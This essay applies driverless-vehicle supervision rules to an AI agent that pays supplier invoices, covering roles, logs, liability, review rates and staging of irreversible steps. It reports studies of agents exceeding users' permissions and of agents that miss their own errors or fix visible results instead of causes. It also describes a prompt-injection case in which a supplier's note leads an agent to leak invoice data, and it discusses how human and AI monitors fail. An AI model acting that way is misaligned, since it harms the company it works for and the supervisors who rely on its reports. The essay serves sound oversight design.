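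Job titles can obscure who has this power. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* considers the usual choice between "assistant" and "driver" too simple and distinguishes six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The paper is about machines that move, but the roles also fit an accounts department. The person who releases the €48,000 is a decision-maker, and the one who asks the bank to recall it after a fraud is a responder. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* treats the label "remote assistant" as one example of an accountability problem that he expects in most safety-critical embodied AI systems. A company could create the same problem by calling someone a "payments assistant" when that person's approval decides where the money goes.

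*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the concept of span of control from management studies and says it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It gives no number and says the answer is likely to vary with the task.

A response time is easier to set. An ordinary request could wait until a day before the invoice is due, because a held payment doesn't block traffic as a stopped vehicle can. Someone should answer a report of suspected fraud within minutes, because the bank may still be able to stop the money. If nobody answers in time, the payment should stay on hold.

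### Records and payment for harm

The furniture maker can easily keep better records than a robotaxi company because everything the supervisor sees is already on a computer. The log should contain the proposal, the evidence on her screen, her name, her answer and how long she took. It should include refusals, which the German list of vehicle data does not. It should also record what the agent actually did, not just what it reported. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate recorder for this purpose, and a gate that limits each approval to the exact action the person reviewed.

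If the €48,000 goes to a criminal, the furniture maker will normally still owe the merchant the money, so it already has a good reason to be careful. Other people have less protection. The agent might wrongly block a small supplier for two months and bankrupt it, or send one supplier's bank details to another. A rule like the one for German vehicle keepers would make the furniture maker compensate such victims even if nobody proved it had been careless, and would require it to insure itself against those claims.

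Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, draws on British vehicle law but divides liability differently across five levels of AI agent. At the two lowest levels, the user supervises closely and remains largely liable. Liability begins to move to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and they carry more of it at level 5 because the user has little control. Insurers would pay victims first, as they do for automated vehicles in Britain. The brief also suggests compulsory logs, identifiers for agents and defined points at which responsibility returns to the user.

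The insurance proposal fits supplier payments well, but the levels of autonomy fit them less well. British law protects a person sitting in a car that drives itself, but she is almost a passenger. The furniture maker is more like the keeper of a robotaxi, because it chose the agent, profits from it and sets its spending cap. The developer should have to reimburse the furniture maker for losses caused by defects in the agent, but greater autonomy alone is a poor reason to release the furniture maker from liability.

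| Vehicle rule | For supplier payments | Related published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Operating area | Approved suppliers and a spending cap | MDDI: limits on tools and services |
| Operational design domain | Kinds of invoice the developer tested | *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*: certified condition for acting |
| Stop, proposal and approval | Payment on hold until a person has checked the new account | *AI Agents Under EU Law*: confirmation before high-impact actions |
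| Vehicle refuses a dangerous instruction | Payment software and bank check the approval | Hossain and colleagues: approval tied to the exact action |
| Qualified supervisor | Named person with accounting experience and fraud training | *Keeping an Eye on AI*: template for competence and authority |
| Supervision ratio | Set from the number and length of requests | *Intelligent AI Delegation*: measure the span of control |
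| Response time | A day before the due date; minutes for suspected fraud | None known |
| Records | Evidence shown, answer, name and time taken | Interface: compulsory logs |
| Keeper's liability and insurance | Furniture maker pays victims, then recovers from the developer | Interface: insurer pays first, but more liability for developers |

### How well people review an agent's work

The human supervisor is the weakest point of this scheme. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% comes from paid professional testers who had to approve an AI agent's commands while working with it on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

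Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with the automatic check as the default for many customers. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Still, the gap is very large. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they had stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through.

People may supervise better when they are asked a few substantial questions instead of many small ones. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of that difference must arise because plans are wrong more often than single commands, but it is also consistent with users giving plans more thought.

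The information on the screen also matters. Hossain and colleagues give an example similar to the furniture maker's. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

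In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the screen combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined statement, twice as long as with the conventional prompt.

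So the furniture maker's supervisor should see a sentence such as "We have never paid this account, and the request to use it came by email on Tuesday." Even then, she might miss many frauds, because she might see only one unsafe request a year, whereas half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe.

A better display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent gives its user. In the final test, with 12 participants, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues were also overconfident. They resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. So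 a supervisor's assurance that she checks carefully is weak evidence that she does.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes. About 60% of the excessive actions went through.

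For supplier payments, firm limits seem better than requiring the agent to ask a person about every unusual invoice, because that person would probably start approving them out of habit. Under a firm limit, the agent could never pay an account outside an approved list, and changing the list would be a separate task with its own procedure.

Many users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

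If the furniture maker's agent asks its supervisor about all 2,000 invoices it handles each month, checking each one for 33 seconds would take her about 18 hours a month. She has the time, but she would hardly be looking after the first few hundred. If the agent asks only about the 30 invoices with a new account, she can phone each of those suppliers. The company could also plant a few false account changes to test whether she calls.

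### When stopping does harm

A driverless car may operate only if it can always reach a reasonably safe stop. Many office tasks have no equivalent stopping point. Suppose the furniture maker also lets its agent switch suppliers. The agent cancels the timber order with the old merchant, then has to stop because of a problem with the new merchant's account. The company has no timber on the way, and the factory may stand idle next week. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, particularly when their actions are consequential and irreversible.

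The best reply is to arrange the task in stages, so that the agent can prepare everything that is easy to undo and leave the irreversible step until last. It would get the new merchant's account checked and the new order confirmed before cancelling the old order. Payments could wait in a list until 4 p.m., and anyone with the authority could remove one before then. For a new account, the agent might send one euro first and the rest only after the merchant has confirmed by telephone that it arrived.

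*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. That would help the supervisor decide where to spend her time, since a wrong entry in the accounts takes a minute to correct, while money sent to a criminal may never be recovered.

Staging doesn't work for every task. An agent defending a computer network against an attack, for example, may do harm whether it stops or continues. The vehicle rules suggest that if nobody can say what a safe stop would be, the agent should not do the task without a person ready to take over.

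### Open-ended tasks

A robotaxi does one job on mapped streets, but the furniture maker might tell a general office agent to cut supply costs by 5%. The agent could negotiate, change suppliers, order less or pay bills late. No list of conditions would cover everything it might encounter, so nobody could test it in advance the way German examiners test a car.

The company can list the agent's powers even though it cannot list the situations the agent will face. Whatever the agent decides to do about costs, it can use only the logins and tools it has. If its bank login allows only payments to listed accounts on the due date, the agent can't pay late or pay an unlisted account.

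This reply is incomplete because actions that are harmless separately can be forbidden in combination. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent was allowed to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, and the harm came from combining these actions. They propose software that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5%. It also blocks an action when it cannot trace where the data came from, much as a driverless car must stop when it loses its connection.

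For a general agent, the vehicle analogy supports a narrower permission than most companies would like. A robotaxi's approval for one town does not cover the next, and an agent's approval to pay suppliers would likewise not cover negotiating prices. The company would need to test negotiation and set limits on it separately, and would lose some of the convenience that makes a general agent attractive.

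### Agents that work faster than people can review

The furniture maker's agent could send 400 payments in the time it takes the supervisor to find a phone number. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents act too quickly and too often for the legally responsible person to control, even when she has only one agent. According to research it cites, control is hardest when a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. For example, an agent can pay an invoice in a moment, but the supervisor may need an hour to find out whether the merchant really changed banks.

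The time a supervisor has to intervene also seems to matter more than her skill. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews studies of people who supervise machines remotely or several at once. In these studies, the time available is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and is often more important than experience. Training a supervisor would therefore not make up for an agent that gives her only three seconds to intervene.

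But a company can choose how fast its agent acts. A payment held until four o'clock is just as useful to the merchant, so the supervisor can have hours instead of seconds to review it. The furniture maker could also cap how much money leaves its account in an hour. Trading firms can't wait because prices move, so they depend more on automatic limits.

Some companies still limit the number of steps instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such short runs are becoming less common as agents take on work that lasts hours. Anthropic made automatic checking the default for many users in August 2026, partly to let its agent work longer without interruption, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

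Using one AI system to check another is the obvious way to keep up, and Anthropic's results suggest that an AI monitor can do better than a tired person. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that a monitoring agent is exposed to the same risks as the agent it monitors, and that noticing a problem doesn't prevent it. For the most important limits, a simple program is safer because nobody can persuade it to allow €60,000 when the limit is €50,000.

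### Many agents with the same mistake

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs payment agents for 300 companies, all on the same AI model, with one supervisor. An update makes the agents misread a popular invoice template, so every account number looks new. All 300 agents start sending the supervisor requests at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Worse, an update might make them all accept a certain kind of forgery, and the supervisor would then get no requests.

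Experiments confirm that copies of a model tend to fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents based on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents based on different models had that of only about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make related errors, especially if they are large or come from the same company. Neither paper tested payments, but a bookkeeping firm should not expect much safety from having a second model check the first.

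The supervisor has a great advantage over Waymo's assistants because held payments can queue without blocking a street. The firm could release each update to ten companies before the other 290 and cap the agents' combined daily payments. If requests suddenly rise tenfold, the system should stop every agent and alert the supervisor that the requests probably share one cause, so that she doesn't work through 300 apparently separate cases.

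The supervisor would still need colleagues. If each of 300 agents sent two requests a day and each telephone check took five minutes, one day's checks would take 50 hours, or more than six working days. One person can be responsible for hundreds of agents only if they rarely send requests or if she doesn't really check them.

A regulator cannot work out how many reviewers a firm needs from how accurate its agents are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases. A bookkeeping firm should therefore have to measure how much review its own agents need before it decides how many people to employ.

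### Errors the agent does not report

The German procedure begins when the car recognises a problem, which AI agents are not good at doing. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failures by six AI models on long computer tasks. They then put each agent back into its own failed attempt, after the mistake, to see whether it would notice. The agents noticed in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The mistakes typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the end.

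Greater skill brought only a modest improvement in the study, though newer models may well do better. The best model completed 85% of the tasks when it started afresh, compared with 5% for the weakest, but it noticed its own mistakes only about 18 percentage points more often. Agents also tended to fix the visible result and leave the cause alone. For example, a payment agent might correct a wrong total in the monthly report but leave the wrong account number in the supplier's file.

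A supervisor who waits for requests would miss most of this, just as she would never hear about a car that misreads a worn line. In payments, however, the trigger doesn't have to depend on the agent. A simple program can compare the account number on the payment with the one on file and be right every time, whereas a car has no equally simple way to tell whether a line is solid. The company should use such programs for as many triggers as possible, including duplicate invoices, round sums and payments just under the cap.

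Other errors leave no such trace, such as when the agent pays for timber that never arrived. Suppliers and warehouse staff will notice some of them. For the rest, someone has to check a sample of the payments that the agent treated as correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers limited the agent beforehand, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. The vehicle procedure concentrates on a single moment of approval, which is too narrow for agents.

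Supervisors should often receive feedback from these checks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults had come in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly.

### Several companies in several countries

A robotaxi company may build its own driving system, own the cars and employ the assistants, but the furniture maker's agent could involve an American model developer, an Irish software firm that built the agent, a German deployer and a supervisor in Manila. If €48,000 disappears, each of them can blame another. Interface calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds that deployers often end up with the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations.

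The merchant may soon have an agent too, and the two agents could settle the change of account directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents; in the second, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules; in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each step, the company that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the controls itself. The furniture maker can stop its own agent but has no power over the merchant's.

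The keeper rule is the best answer, because the victim doesn't have to find out who was at fault. The furniture maker has an address, a bank account and insurance in the country where it does business, so it should pay first and can then claim against the others. Under Singapore's framework, companies should settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with one another, according to a guide on the legal site Mondaq. But a small firm won't get generous terms from a large developer, so it also needs a legal right to recover its losses. Europe's new product liability rules wouldn't help much here, because they mainly cover injury and private property.

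The same rule would be harsh on a private person who uses an agent to pay household bills, because she can't test the agent or easily insure it. The company that sells her the service should have the keeper's duties instead.

### Whether to name an individual

The evidence on human review adds urgency to Elish's warning about people who take the blame for machines, whom legal scholars call "liability sponges". *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis that finds this risk in the EU's oversight rules, and adds that stronger human oversight may weaken the other safeguards. The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online commentary, uses the Uber crash in Arizona to argue that the law cannot make a person attentive at the exact moment an automated system fails.

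One alternative is to hold only the company liable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. Routine supplier payments need only governance. Nobody looks at them individually, so anyone named as responsible for them would be responsible in name only, and the furniture maker should pay when one goes wrong.

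The case for holding a named person responsible is stronger for the payment to a changed bank account. The person approving it has few requests, enough time and a telephone, so she can check whether the change is genuine. If she releases €48,000 without calling, it is fair for her employer to hold that against her. But if she gets 400 requests a day, the finance director who set that number should answer for the result.
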